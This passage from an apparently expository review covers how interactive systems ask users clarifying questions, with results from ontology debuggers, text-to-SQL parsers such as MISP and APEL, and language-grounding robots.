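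Most of the time saved came from students spending less time on each item. Those who wrote their own test cases needed only 13% more of them, but took over 50% longer on each. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to one by repeated halving takes about ten yes/no answers, and both groups were close to that number, so the entropy strategy had little room to improve on the students' own choice of statements. The questions mainly saved students the work of thinking of a statement and writing it in logical notation.

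The students' knowledge of the domain may have mattered more than the method. More than 85% of the sessions on the university ontology ended with every error found, compared with 57% on the IT ontology. Rodler and colleagues suggest that the students knew more about universities.

The study is weaker evidence about unprompted correction than the table might suggest. The students who wrote test cases chose what to assert, but they used the same debugger as the students who were asked questions. It calculated the candidate repairs, removed those that contradicted each new test case, and showed the rest. No group read through the ontology and corrected it by hand, as Pizzorno did with parses and as users of some database systems do with queries. The results therefore measure how much being asked adds to a tool that already locates the errors. A person who edits freely may also add a missing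 statement or fix an error that has not yet caused a false conclusion. Neither would have counted here, because the only errors were planted ones that the debugger could locate.

The participants also differed from the usual experts. All were students at one university who had just taken a course on ontologies, and the handout contained the information they needed. A doctor debugging a medical ontology may know the domain much better and the notation much less, and has no handout to check. In the study with people, everyone who answered questions got the ones with the highest information gain, so the evidence that this strategy beats split-in-half comes only from the simulations.

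### One wrong answer can be enough

In the main study, about a quarter of the students made at least one mistake in a test case or an answer. Mistakes were equally common with both methods.

The debugger is especially vulnerable to wrong answers because it gives any candidate that contradicts an answer a probability of zero. Suppose the user thinks of "university members" as staff and says that John is not one. The debugger then rules out every statement except the first two. It asks whether John is a student, and the user says yes. It therefore identifies the second statement, "every student is a university member", as the error, although that statement is true. Deleting it removes the false conclusion about John's pension, so nothing warns the user that the third statement, which is the wrong one, is still in the ontology. A debugger that allowed for wrong answers would have kept the third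 statement as a candidate with a lower probability.

A low error rate is enough to spoil many sessions. If each answer has an independent 2.5% chance of being wrong, a session of 11.6 questions has about a 25% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, that figure would be about 70%.

In the first study, the students wrote 244 test cases. Of the 174 positive ones, 18 were wrong (10%), and of the 70 negative ones, 17 were wrong (24%). About two thirds of the wrong test cases had a complicated logical form. The students wrote these statements themselves, though, so the gap between positive and negative cases may not hold for yes and no answers to a debugger's questions.

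The students could not judge their own success. In the first study, they were on average 83% confident that they had found the true repair, but only 34% had. Those who failed were slightly more confident than those who succeeded. In the main study, confidence averaged 93% after answering questions and 92% after writing test cases, but only about 72% of sessions ended with every error found. Giving more weight to confident answers would therefore do little to improve a debugger. The students' behaviour may be a better signal. In the first study, those who succeeded spent seven more minutes and wrote more test cases than those who failed, but clicked less. Those who failed edited, deleted and re-entered what they had written more often. Rodler and colleagues suggest treating unusually frequent editing as a sign that a user needs help.

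An answer can also be wrong because the person reads the question too loosely. *An Ontology for the Social Determinants of Health Domain* (2022) describes using OntoDebug on a new ontology. One statement its builders marked as true was "Food insecurity SubClassOf Economic stability". In logic, this means that food insecurity is a kind of economic stability. The builders presumably meant that food insecurity belongs under the topic of economic stability. The crowd workers who named Kalipharma similarly gave a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

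*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) replaces the human expert with a language model, which checks uncertain matches between the terms of two ontologies. The paper compares the model with simulated experts who give wrong answers at fixed rates from 0% to 30%. It acknowledges that real experts do not spread their errors so evenly. In the Klagenfurt studies, errors were concentrated in complicated statements.

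### Questions that are easier to answer

Because negative test cases were wrong more often, Rodler and colleagues suggest favouring questions that probably have the answer "yes". This would make sessions longer, by an amount they do not calculate. A question with an 80% chance of "yes" gives 0.72 bits of information on average, instead of 1 for an evenly balanced question, so a session that needs 12 balanced questions would need about 17 of these. Each extra question is another chance to make a mistake, and they did not test whether fewer sessions would fail overall.

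An easier remedy is to choose the simplest wording for a question already worth asking. Different statements can divide the candidates in the same way. In 2018, Rodler proposed finding the best division first, then picking the shortest or easiest to understand of the statements that produce it. This makes the question easier for the user without reducing what the debugger learns from the answer.

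This requires a measure of difficulty. Rodler and colleagues built one from an exercise in which the students of the first study matched logical statements to English translations. The students gave the right translation an average confidence of 0.95 on statement forms that two experts had classed as easy, and 0.55 on hard ones. Nested expressions and negation caused trouble. The resulting score has a maximum of 1, which goes to "every X is a Y". "No undergraduate has a degree" scores only 0.25 when written as "an undergraduate is not something that has some degree", and 0.29 when written as "an undergraduate has only things that are not degrees".

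They tested the score on the 23 students of the main study, who each judged 25 statements as true or false from a written description. The score correlated much more strongly with how hard the students found a form of statement (−0.70) than with how often they judged it correctly (0.36). Still, the students made more mistakes on the half that the score rated as harder. The score tended to overestimate difficulty, and the students almost always understood the statements it rated as easy. A debugger could use it to avoid hard questions or to add explanations to them.

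A later debugger, OntoDebug, can ask about several statements at once. One of its questions, on a deliberately faulty teaching ontology about koalas, asks whether a koala with a PhD is a koala and whether it is a person. The user must check both statements before answering "yes". A plain "no" shows only that at least one is false, not which.

Rodler and Eichholzer (2019), in *A New Expert Questioning Approach to More Efficient Fault Localization in Ontologies*, point out that people handle such bundles of statements differently. A "minimalist" names one false statement and stops. A "pragmatist" goes down the list, confirming the true statements until reaching the first false one. A "maximalist" judges every statement. A debugger that plans for only a yes or no misjudges how much it will learn from each type of person.

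They propose asking about one statement at a time. Every user then answers in the same way, a "no" identifies which statement is false, and the debugger can use each judgement to choose the next question. *On Expert Behaviors and Question Types for Efficient Query-Based Ontology Fault Localization* (Rodler, 2020) summarises the experiments on faulty real ontologies. With bundled questions, the least efficient way of answering took up to 140% more effort than the best, and the pragmatist usually did best. Single-statement questions required fewer judgements in two thirds of the cases. They also cut the waiting time between questions by at least 80%, because the debugger had fewer possible questions to search.

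The algorithm asks only about statements already in the ontology. In the example with four statements, it could ask "Is every C a D?" but not "Is w a C?", which is a conclusion. Each question would test a single candidate, so if all candidates were equally probable, the search would take 2.25 questions on average instead of two. The experiments also limited the bundles to statements in the ontology, so they do not show how single statements compare with the best questions about conclusions.

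These experiments also modelled experts who differ in how much they say but never say anything false. Single statements may well be easier to judge correctly, but only a study with people could show that. As another safeguard, OntoDebug treats any statement the user leaves unmarked as unknown, so users who are unsure do not have to guess.

*Interactively Diagnosing Errors in a Semantic Parser* (2024) proposes the same kind of search for errors in a system that interprets language using hand-written linguistic knowledge. Such a system may contain a wrong statement about which categories belong to which, and so misinterpret every sentence that depends on it. The user answers questions in ordinary language, and the answers narrow down which piece of knowledge is at fault. A correction to that knowledge would carry over to later sentences, whereas an answer in the 2016 parser experiment changed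 the analysis of only one. The user has to suspect an error before the questioning starts. Errors in grammar rules may still need an expert, but even an incomplete diagnosis can show the expert where to begin.

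## Database queries: asking about the query, asking about its result, or letting users edit

With some training, the user of an ontology debugger can read the statements it asks about, but people who ask questions of a database often cannot read SQL, the language in which its queries are written. For example, the query for the age of the youngest person in a table is `SELECT MIN(age) FROM people`. A text-to-SQL system writes such queries from questions in plain English, so the person who knows what the question meant may not understand any of the candidate queries.

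The system can involve the user in three ways. It can ask in plain words about one part of the query, show several possible results and ask which is right, or display the query and let the user edit it.

Most of the experiments use one of two test sets. WikiSQL pairs 80,654 questions with queries over 24,241 Wikipedia tables. Its queries all return one column of one table, sometimes counted or averaged, for the rows that meet certain conditions. Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases, and its queries can join several tables, group rows or contain other queries. Researchers measure either the share of a system's queries that match the reference query (match accuracy) or the share that return the same result when run (execution accuracy). The accuracies below are match accuracies unless otherwise noted.

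### Asking about one part of the query

*Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes MISP, a system that lets an existing text-to-SQL parser ask users questions. The parser writes a query in steps, for example choosing the column to return, then a function such as a count, then the column for a condition, and gives each choice a probability. When the probability of a choice falls below a threshold, MISP stops and asks the user a yes/no question about it. The questions are worded from templates, such as "Does the system need to return information about" followed by the name of the column.

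After a "yes", the parser moves on. After a "no", MISP rules out that choice and the parser proposes another. Once the user has rejected the first choice and three alternatives, MISP stops asking and keeps the first choice. MISP's rule for choosing questions resembles uncertainty sampling, applied to the parts of a single query. MISP doesn't calculate a question's expected information gain, and it evaluates only the latest choice, not what an answer would imply for the rest of the query.

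In the first tests, a simulated user compared each proposed part with the reference query and always answered correctly. The table gives results on WikiSQL with two parsers, the older SQLNet and the stronger SQLova. DialSQL, an earlier system, used a separately trained neural network to find errors in a finished query and then offered the user alternatives. Its code was not public, so Yao and colleagues copied its score from the DialSQL paper.

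| System | Accuracy, SQLNet | Questions per query | Accuracy, SQLova | Questions per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 0.615 | 0 | 0.797 | 0 |
| DialSQL | 0.690 | 2.4 | not tested | not tested |
| MISP, threshold 0.8 | 0.729 | 1.1 | 0.880 | 0.5 |
| MISP, threshold 0.95 | 0.782 | 1.7 | 0.912 | 0.8 |
| MISP, asks about every part, up to 3 alternatives | 0.870 | 7.1 | 0.955 | 6.5 |
| MISP, asks about every part, up to 10 alternatives | 0.932 | 7.4 | 0.985 | 6.6 |

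When the system asks only about choices to which SQLNet gives a probability below 0.95, each question adds almost 10 percentage points of accuracy. Asking about every part of the query, with the same limit of three alternatives, takes 5.3 more questions per query and adds another 8.8 points, or less than 2 points per question. SQLNet's errors are concentrated in its low-probability choices, so a simple threshold finds many of them with few questions.

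Yao and colleagues also tried a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, running the parser ten times with random parts of its network switched off and checking how much the probability of each choice varied. With SQLNet, when both measures led to about 1.1 questions per query, 23% of the questions chosen by the plain probability were about choices the parser already had right, compared with 35% for the variation measure.

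The method worked less well on Spider, where the parser, SyntaxSQLNet, got only 19% of queries right without asking questions. A threshold of 0.95 raised this to 30%, with 3.9 questions per query. About 60% of the questions chosen by probability concerned errors that the user could not correct, either because the correct option was too far down the parser's list or because an earlier mistake had ruled out a correct answer. For example, if the parser has set a condition on the wrong column, no value for that condition can be correct. Asking about every part, with up to ten alternatives, took 14.9 questions per query and still got only 52% of queries right.

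### People who had not asked the question

Yao and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with three graduate students who knew only basic SQL. For each parser, the students worked through 100 questions drawn at random from a test set. They saw each question and the table's column names.

| Parser and test set | Parser alone | With simulated user | With students |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet, WikiSQL | 0.580 | 0.770 | 0.633 |
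| SQLova, WikiSQL | 0.830 | 0.920 | 0.837 |
| SyntaxSQLNet, Spider | 0.180 | 0.290 | 0.230 |

The students' answers produced 28% of the simulated gain with SQLNet, 45% with SyntaxSQLNet and only 8% with SQLova. SQLova's execution accuracy was slightly lower with the students' answers (0.880) than without them (0.890).

The students often didn't know what the questions meant, because other people had written them. One WikiSQL question reads "name the city for kanjiža". To confirm the right condition, a person has to know that the table lists Kanjiža as an "Urban Settlement", which the column names don't reveal. Yao and colleagues examined the cases where a student and the simulated user chose differently with SQLova. In 80% of them, the question was ambiguous or the reference query was wrong.

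To check this explanation, Yao and colleagues let the students see the table's contents and the reference query before starting. Accuracy with SQLova rose to 0.907, close to the simulated 0.920. The result supports the explanation, but the students had been given the solution, so high accuracy was almost guaranteed. People asking their own questions know what they mean but may not know how the database records it, so their accuracy would probably fall between 0.837 and 0.907. Yao and colleagues suggested having participants in future studies write their own questions after seeing a few rows of the table.

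### Retraining on the answers

In MISP, an answer corrects one query, and the parser can make the same mistake for the next user. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, kept the answers as training data. They retrained the parser after every 1,000 user questions, on everything collected up to then. Each query contributed three kinds of step:

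- If the parser gave its choice a probability of at least 0.95, the system did not ask and counted the choice as correct.
- If the user confirmed a choice, that choice became a training example.
- If the user rejected every option, the step got a weight of zero and had no effect on training.

The first rule is risky, because a parser that is confident and wrong trains itself to repeat the error. Without it, however, the parser would learn only from the few steps it had asked about. The paper includes a mathematical analysis of this risk. Let T be the number of steps in a query and ε the lowest error rate per step that this kind of parser can reach in training. A parser trained entirely on expert labels then has an expected cost of Tε. For the parser that learns from users, the cost J has an upper limit:

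J ≤ T(ε + 2Tℓē) + a constant

Here ē is the average probability that the parser is confident and wrong at a step, and ℓ is the largest possible loss at one step. The extra term disappears if the parser is never confidently wrong, and it grows with the square of the query's length. The proof requires convexity, which neural parsers don't have, so for them it suggests that ē is worth watching but doesn't guarantee the result.

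The experimental results match the analysis. The researchers trained SQLova on 10% of WikiSQL's 56,355 training examples and presented the rest as questions from simulated users. Its final accuracy was 0.776, compared with 0.794 for a parser trained on expert labels for the same questions. The system used less than 10% as many annotations as that parser, counting each user answer or each step of an expert-written query as one annotation. Starting with 5% of the examples gave an accuracy of 0.761. With 1%, or about 500 examples, the parser was often wrong when confident, and every system that learned from users did much worse.

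Some of the saving comes from not asking about steps that the parser already gets right. A version with a perfect error detector needed only 6% of the annotations to match full expert labelling. Parsers that retrained only on their own output did far worse than those that learned from users' answers. On Spider, the parser fell well short of the one trained on expert labels. The simulated users never made mistakes, and a user's time still has a cost, though a lower one than an expert's. Yao and colleagues left both problems to later studies.

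They also tested a system that asked the user only whether the final result was right and trained on the queries whose results the user approved. It did worse, because a wrong query can return the right result by chance. Real users would also have trouble judging the results, since someone who asks how many students have a grade average above 3.5 doesn't already know whether 103 is correct.

### Choosing between results on an invented database

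A query's result is much easier to judge when the database is tiny. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) applies this in a system called APEL, which generates a small database, runs the candidate queries on it and asks a person which result is correct.

The main example is the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." One candidate query returns every first name that appears among both the cat owners and the dog owners. Another returns the first names of students who each own both animals. Even an expert may miss the difference when reading the queries, and on many databases they return the same names. APEL can generate a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The first query returns "Alice" and the second doesn't. Anyone who looks at the records can see that no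 student called Alice owns both, so the first query must be wrong.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, writes up to 4,000 queries for the request. APEL merges those that return the same results on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 largest groups as candidates. Each group's probability is its share of the queries in those 16 groups.
2. APEL searches for a small database on which the likeliest candidates give different results.
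3. The annotator sees the request, the database and up to six results, and chooses one of them or "none of the above".
4. APEL updates the probabilities and may ask again, up to three times per annotator.

The update uses Bayes' rule. With s for a candidate query, i for the invented database, s(i) for the result of running s on it, and r for the annotator's response,

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) × p(r | s(i))

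The last factor is the chance that the annotator gives response r if s is the correct query. Zhong and colleagues first assumed that annotators know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick an option at random. Suppose APEL starts with a probability of 0.6 for the query with the mistake and 0.4 for the correct one, and the annotator has three options: the result with Alice, the result without her, and "none of the above". An annotator then chooses the right result with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the annotator picks the result without Alice, the correct query rises to

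0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84

If a second annotator agrees, the probability reaches 0.98. If the second annotator picks the result with Alice, the two answers cancel out and the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4. The ontology debugger could not recover from a wrong answer in this way.

A good database for a question has to be informative and simple. APEL scores informativeness by expected information gain and simplicity by the number of records, with a maximum of 30. Its search, which Zhong and colleagues call "fuzz-then-drop", generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest gain. Then it repeatedly removes a random 5% of the records. If a removal lowers the gain, it tries other random removals, up to 20 times, before accepting a loss. APEL runs the search three times and uses the best small database it finds, leaving out tables and columns that no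 candidate query mentions.

With a simulated annotator who never made mistakes, APEL chose the correct query for 91% of the Spider requests tested, after an average of 1.8 questions. Codex's first guess was correct for 72%, and the 16 candidates included the correct query for 94%. Asking a single question about one of Spider's own sample databases gave 86% accuracy, compared with 81% for a single question from APEL. But Spider's databases contained 33,295 records on average, too many for anyone to work out the right answer by looking at them. The databases APEL invented for each request held an average of ten records in total.

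For the human test, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. After a 12-minute video, the students labelled 240 requests, and an average of 2.5 students labelled each one. Students earned $15 to $25 for a batch of 30 requests, which took one to two hours.

| Requests | Codex's first guess | APEL with students | Spider's original experts | Correct query among the candidates |
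|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

Overall, the students were as accurate as the database experts who had written Spider's reference queries, though the students only had to choose among a model's candidates, while the experts had to write queries from scratch. Individual students chose the right result only 72% of the time. The final accuracy could be higher because APEL combined different students' answers with Codex's probabilities. It also estimated each student's reliability from how often they agreed with the other students and with Codex.

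The experts' 75% means that a quarter of Spider's reference queries in the sample were wrong. Two of the researchers labelled all 240 requests with APEL, investigated every disagreement with Spider, and corrected 61 queries. Some of the errors would matter to a user. For a request for each singer's number of concerts, Spider's query left out singers who had given none. For a request for the youngest person, its query returned one name even if several people were equally young. Spider's lead author accepted the corrections. Because the researchers used APEL to make the corrections, an error that none of APEL's questions exposed would still count as correct in scoring both the experts and the students.

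APEL's annotators, like MISP's students, had to interpret other people's requests. One request was for the number of friends Kyle has, in a database with two Kyles, and some students spent a long time guessing what it meant. Some also found the work boring or tiring, such as when they had to add 170,115 and 50,456. The method might cost less than hiring experts, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure this, and they did not retrain a parser on the labels.

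### Letting people edit the query

Both kinds of question assume that the person can't correct the SQL directly. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared MISP with direct editing in a study of 26 people from a university community. Nine were new to SQL, ten had intermediate skills and seven were experienced.

The study used only incorrect queries, which a strong parser had written for Spider. Participants had 45 minutes to repair as many as they could. In the baseline condition, they could look at the tables and the query's result, and edited the SQL by hand. The other three conditions each added an aid. DIY explained the query step by step, showed intermediate results and let users change individual tables or columns from a menu. SQLVis drew the query as a diagram. The third aid was MISP's dialogue in a chat window. The system assigned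 queries and conditions at random.

| Condition | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair | Participants who ranked it most useful | Participants who ranked it least useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | 55% | 110 s | 7 | 6 |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 s | 13 | 0 |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 s | 5 | 4 |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 129 s | 1 | 16 |

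The differences in accuracy and overall time could easily be due to chance. Time differed significantly only on easy queries, where editing by hand took 32 seconds on average and the dialogue took 96.

Participants complained that the dialogue often failed to fix the query and sometimes introduced new errors. One asked the system to change a column in one part of the query, and it also changed a column in another part. It gave no reasons for its suggestions, so users had to check each new query themselves. Sometimes none of the options it offered made sense, and a query with several errors needed more than one choice. By contrast, DIY's short explanations helped people find errors. However, about half of the participants didn't find DIY useful for repairing them, because its menus could replace a part of a query but not add or remove one.

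The two studies made different comparisons, so their results don't simply contradict each other. Yao and colleagues compared MISP with a parser working alone, while Ning and colleagues compared it with a person who could correct the parser's output. The studies also used different queries. The 2019 tests included every query a parser wrote, and the parser was often so close to correct that one answer was enough. The 2023 study used only the errors left over from stronger parsers on Spider, and for those errors the right option is less likely to be near the top of the parser's list. Even in 2019, students using MISP on Spider raised accuracy only from 0.18 to 0.23, repairing about 6% of the wrong queries.

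The design of the later study also favoured editing. If a participant ignored the aid on offer, the researchers counted that task as editing by hand, and participants ignored the dialogue in 59% of the tasks that offered it. They probably did this most often when they could see the error at once, which would make editing look faster than it is. Also, 17 of the 26 participants already knew some SQL, and people who can't write SQL are less likely to be able to repair a query by hand. But the novices used the dialogue in only 38% of the tasks that offered it, compared with 86% for DIY and 88% for the diagram.

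Since every query was wrong, the study measured how well people repair errors, but not how often they would notice one among correct queries. In the room-booking example, asking first was better if users caught fewer than about three in four errors. Here people repaired just over half of the queries by editing, but asking them questions did no better, so a low rate of successful editing is not enough to justify asking.

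### When the request itself is ambiguous

The parsers in these studies are now far out of date. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems on Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, and the best scored 25% without asking questions. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now score above 80%. Modern systems rarely make the simple mistakes that MISP's questions corrected for SQLNet, but no parser can tell what an ambiguous request means from its words alone.

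Hu and colleagues built a test from requests that human annotators judged realistic and ambiguous. One request is for the number of GitHub issues that "are opened in 2025", which may or may not include older issues reopened that year. The test has just over 300 tasks, and a simulated user answers the system's questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote a query that returned the right result in 51% of the tasks, and no open-source model exceeded 27%.

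Poor questions explain only part of the failures. One of the best open models, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded in 26% of the tasks when it had to ask, and in 52% when the researchers told it the intended reading of every ambiguous phrase. Even if it asked perfect questions, this model would still fail almost half of the tasks. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a similar check on another test, BIRD-Interact. An agent given all the important clarifications in advance still failed 129 of 300 tasks in the smaller version and 375 of 600 in the full one. The study excluded those tasks and compared ways of asking on the rest.

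*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that some models write SQL better than they ask questions. The researchers made clear tasks ambiguous, for example by deleting a definition the system needed, and gave the system a follow-up request after it solved a task. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, completed both parts in 8.67% of the tasks when it had to follow a set dialogue, and in 17.00% when it could decide when to explore the database and when to ask. In the set dialogue, it did worse on the first part than all six other models. Its success rate rose significantly when the researchers gave it the clarification dialogues that two of those models had held with the user.

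A system can sometimes avoid asking a question. If "revenue" might mean gross or net, it can return both columns. Hu and colleagues count such an answer as correct and as requiring no effort from the user. This works only when the possible meanings fit in one readable table.

### Which of the remaining questions to ask

Qiu and colleagues applied expected information gain to whole queries instead of checking each part against a threshold. A language model writes several candidate queries with probabilities, and the system finds where they differ. In one example, the request "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales" produces four candidates with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. They differ in the starting date, in whether to show every column or only names and ID numbers, and in whether to include the marketing department. A question about the department has an expected gain of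 0.72 bits. Questions about the date and the columns each have an expected gain of 0.97 bits, although most users would care much more about the date.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 Spider requests for which the model gave its best candidate a probability below 0.7. With simulated answers, execution accuracy was 76.6% with expected information gain, 73.4% with a version that ignored the candidates' probabilities, and 70.1% with randomly chosen questions. Expected information gain got about 19 more requests right than random questions did. The paper doesn't report how many questions each rule asked, so the comparison doesn't show whether better questions also save users time. The simulated users never made mistakes, and Qiu and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work.

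*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) asks a question only if the answer would change the result. Suppose a user requests total revenue from a table with three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order whose amount is missing. The user may or may not want pending orders included, and someone could also look up the missing amount. SQL skips missing values when it adds, so the total on the stored data is $100 either way. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the total is $150 with the pending order and $100 without it, so the assistant needs to know which one the user wants. If the user says that only completed orders count, nobody has to look up the amount.

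AskWise runs the candidate queries on each possible version of the data. It asks about a choice only after finding two combinations of query and data that differ in that choice alone and give different results. It stops when all the remaining combinations give the same result. Liang and colleagues tested it on 120 invented sales tasks, each with one uncertain meaning and three uncertain records. Asking about everything took four questions per task, and 79% of those questions made no difference to the result. AskWise asked an average of 0.8 questions per task and always reached the right answer. A system that ran one of the candidate queries without asking was wrong 30% of the time. The tests assumed that the true meaning is among the candidates and that users always answer truthfully.

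The experiment also compared asking the first question that was known to matter with searching for the most informative one. The search saved only 0.025 questions per task and needed 0.62 more query runs, so it is worthwhile only if sparing the user one question is worth more than about 25 runs. That is likely with a small database, where a query takes a fraction of a second, but less likely with a company's largest tables.

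Checking results on the stored data alone can hide an ambiguity. In another test, Liang and colleagues took pairs of queries that represented two readings of the same request, swapped two values in one column and ran both queries again. In 424 of the 1,206 pairs, the two queries returned the same result before the swap and different results after it. The hidden difference is harmless to a user who wants one figure from correct data, but it can cause errors later for someone who saves the query and runs it every month. An invented database like APEL's would reveal the difference when the user first makes the request.

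### Easier questions, and real people to answer them

Recent systems also try to make answering easier. *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a system that turns each ambiguity into a targeted question, shown with relevant details from the database. It then rewrites the user's request with the answers and checks the new version for further ambiguities before writing any SQL. Hu and colleagues replace the conversation with a panel that gives a short list of meanings for each ambiguous phrase and a slider for vague amounts such as "high". Users see the query and its result as soon as they choose, and can go back and compare another choice. They can also reject an ambiguity that the system has wrongly flagged, which limits the harm done by a bad question. The panel combines all three approaches, since users answer a question, look at a result and revise their choices freely.

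Most of these results depend on simulated users, which can be too helpful. Huo and colleagues gave several simulators questions that a fair one should refuse, such as attempts to get the solution. Ordinary simulators, which have a language model play the user, failed up to 67% of the time. Huo and colleagues built one that sorts each question into one of three types before replying, which cut the failure rate to as little as 2.7%.

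They also had human experts answer seven models' questions on 100 tasks and compared the models' success rates with their success rates with simulated users. The correlation was 0.84 for the new simulator and 0.61 for an ordinary one based on the same model, GPT-4o. A correlation shows whether the same models do well with both kinds of user, but not whether they do equally well with both. MISP's questions helped both the students and the simulated user on all three parsers, but the students gained less than half as much.

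*PleaSQLarify* (2026) reports a study in which twelve people used a system that picks informative differences between the candidate queries and shows them in a visual interface. Participants discovered readings of their requests that they had not thought of, and felt more in control of the result. The first finding suggests that questions can help people decide what they want. For example, someone may choose between two meanings of "revenue" only after a question shows them that both exist. Experiments with simulated users can't test this, because a simulated user starts with one fixed meaning.

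## A robot that asks about the current command or about something else

Someone who doubts a database query can run it and inspect the result, but a robot that misunderstands "Put the pallet on the truck" may move a heavy load to the wrong place before anyone notices. To carry out the command, the robot has to work out which pallet and which truck the speaker means. Roboticists call this grounding, which means linking the words of a command to objects, places and actions in the world.

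In *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (2013), Deits, Tellex and colleagues gave a robot three ways to ask about a command. It could ask a yes/no question about one phrase and one object, such as "Do you mean this truck?" It could ask an open question about a phrase, such as "What do you mean by 'the pallet'?" It could also ask the person to rephrase the whole command. The robot asked whichever question had the highest expected information gain.

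### Which phrase, and which kind of question

Different measures of how unsure a robot is about a phrase can give conflicting results. Suppose a yard has two trucks, each with a probability of 0.5 of being the one meant by "the truck". It also has five pallets. One has a probability of 0.6 of being the one meant by "the pallet", and the other four have 0.1 each.

The robot is 50% sure of its most likely truck and 60% sure of its most likely pallet, so it would ask about the truck if it considered only the best candidate for each. If it chose by entropy, it would ask about the pallet, which has 1.77 bits of uncertainty against 1 bit for the truck. Neither measure accounts for what the answer will reveal. Asking "Do you mean this truck?" gains 1 bit of information, and asking "Do you mean this pallet?" about the most likely pallet gains 0.97 bits.

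An open question about the pallet could give the robot all 1.77 bits, provided it understands the reply. If it understands replies like "the one by the fence" only half the time, and otherwise learns nothing, the average gain falls to 0.89 bits and the yes/no question about the truck is the best choice again. If the robot asks for a rephrased command, the speaker doesn't know which phrase to change, which is the usual weakness of generic questions.

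Deits and colleagues' robot understood commands more accurately than in earlier work by choosing the kind of question and its subject together. It also asked fewer questions than it did with simpler selection rules.

These questions are all clarifications, and they help only if the robot already has some idea of what the words mean. A robot that has never learned the word "heavy" learns little from hearing that the speaker wants the heavy box. It first needs examples of heavy things, which the person giving the command could supply. The robot could also ask that person about words unrelated to the command.

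### Questions that help the next user

In *Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions* (2017), Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues tested such questions with a real robot. In each game, a person chose one of four objects on a table and described it, for example as "a yellow bottle with water filled in it". The robot asked about some of the eight other objects on tables at its sides, then pointed to its guess at which of the four the person meant. The layout imitates the situation of a household robot that learns words from nearby things before it fetches something from another room.

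The robot dropped small words such as "a" and "with" and treated each remaining word as a separate property. For each word it trained a classifier, a program that judges whether the word fits an object. The classifiers used camera images and data from earlier sessions in which the robot had handled the objects, so the robot could in principle learn "heavy" as well as "yellow". When guessing, the robot ignored a word until its classifier had at least two objects that the word fitted and two that it didn't.

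To guess, the robot gave each object o a score, summed over the words p in the description:

score(o) = Σ d(p, o) κ(p, o)

Here d is 1 if the classifier accepts the object as a match for the word and −1 if it rejects it. The weight κ measures the classifier's reliability on the examples it already has. If a "yellow" classifier with reliability 0.6 accepts an object and a "bottle" classifier with reliability 0.2 rejects it, the object scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

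The robot could ask two kinds of question. About four times in five, it chose a word with too few examples and asked the person to point out an object that the word described. If the person answered "none", the robot treated all eight objects as negative examples. The rest of the time, it pointed to an object and asked whether the person would use a certain word for it. It chose these questions by uncertainty sampling, favouring words with weak classifiers and picking the object on which the word's classifier was least reliable.

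Thomason and colleagues compared two versions of the robot. The baseline asked three questions per game, all about words in the current description. The inquisitive version asked five, and could ask about any word it had heard before. For example, it might ask about "heavy" when someone had described a blue cylinder. Both versions asked what words meant, not which of the four objects the person wanted.

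Thirty students and university employees took part over three rounds, each with new objects to describe. Each person played two games with only one version, and each version had five players per round. In the third round, both versions asked three on-topic questions, so they differed only in what they had learned earlier.

| Round | Inquisitive version's questions per game | Baseline correct | Inquisitive correct |
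|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, all on-topic | 17.5% | 35% |
| 2 | 5, on-topic or off-topic | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 3, all on-topic | 17.5% | 32.5% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The baseline did worse, which Thomason and colleagues attribute to classifiers trained on very few examples.

The inquisitive version did better than the baseline in every round, but the results are weak evidence on whether off-topic questions helped. Its lead was largest in round 1, when it had no earlier words to ask about and differed from the baseline only in asking more questions. Neither version improved from the first round to the last. By round 3, the inquisitive version had asked 100 questions and the baseline 60, so the extra answers could explain its lead even if going off-topic made no difference. It could ask off-topic questions only in round 2, so at most 50 of its questions were off-topic.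 With ten games per version, the 15-point gap in round 3 equals one and a half games.

After playing, participants rated the robot on a five-point scale. They found the inquisitive version better at understanding them, more fun, and more like a robot they would use to fetch things from another room. Its users complained about too many questions slightly more than the baseline's users did in round 2, but not in round 1, when it asked just as many. People may therefore have been bothered more by how irrelevant the questions were than by how many there were. However, each average comes from only five people, and participants may have just enjoyed playing with the robot that guessed right more often.

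### A policy that learns when to ask

Both versions of the robot asked a fixed number of questions, regardless of how sure they were. In *Learning a Policy for Opportunistic Active Learning*, Padmakumar, Stone and Mooney (2018) instead used reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The result is a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on what the program can observe.

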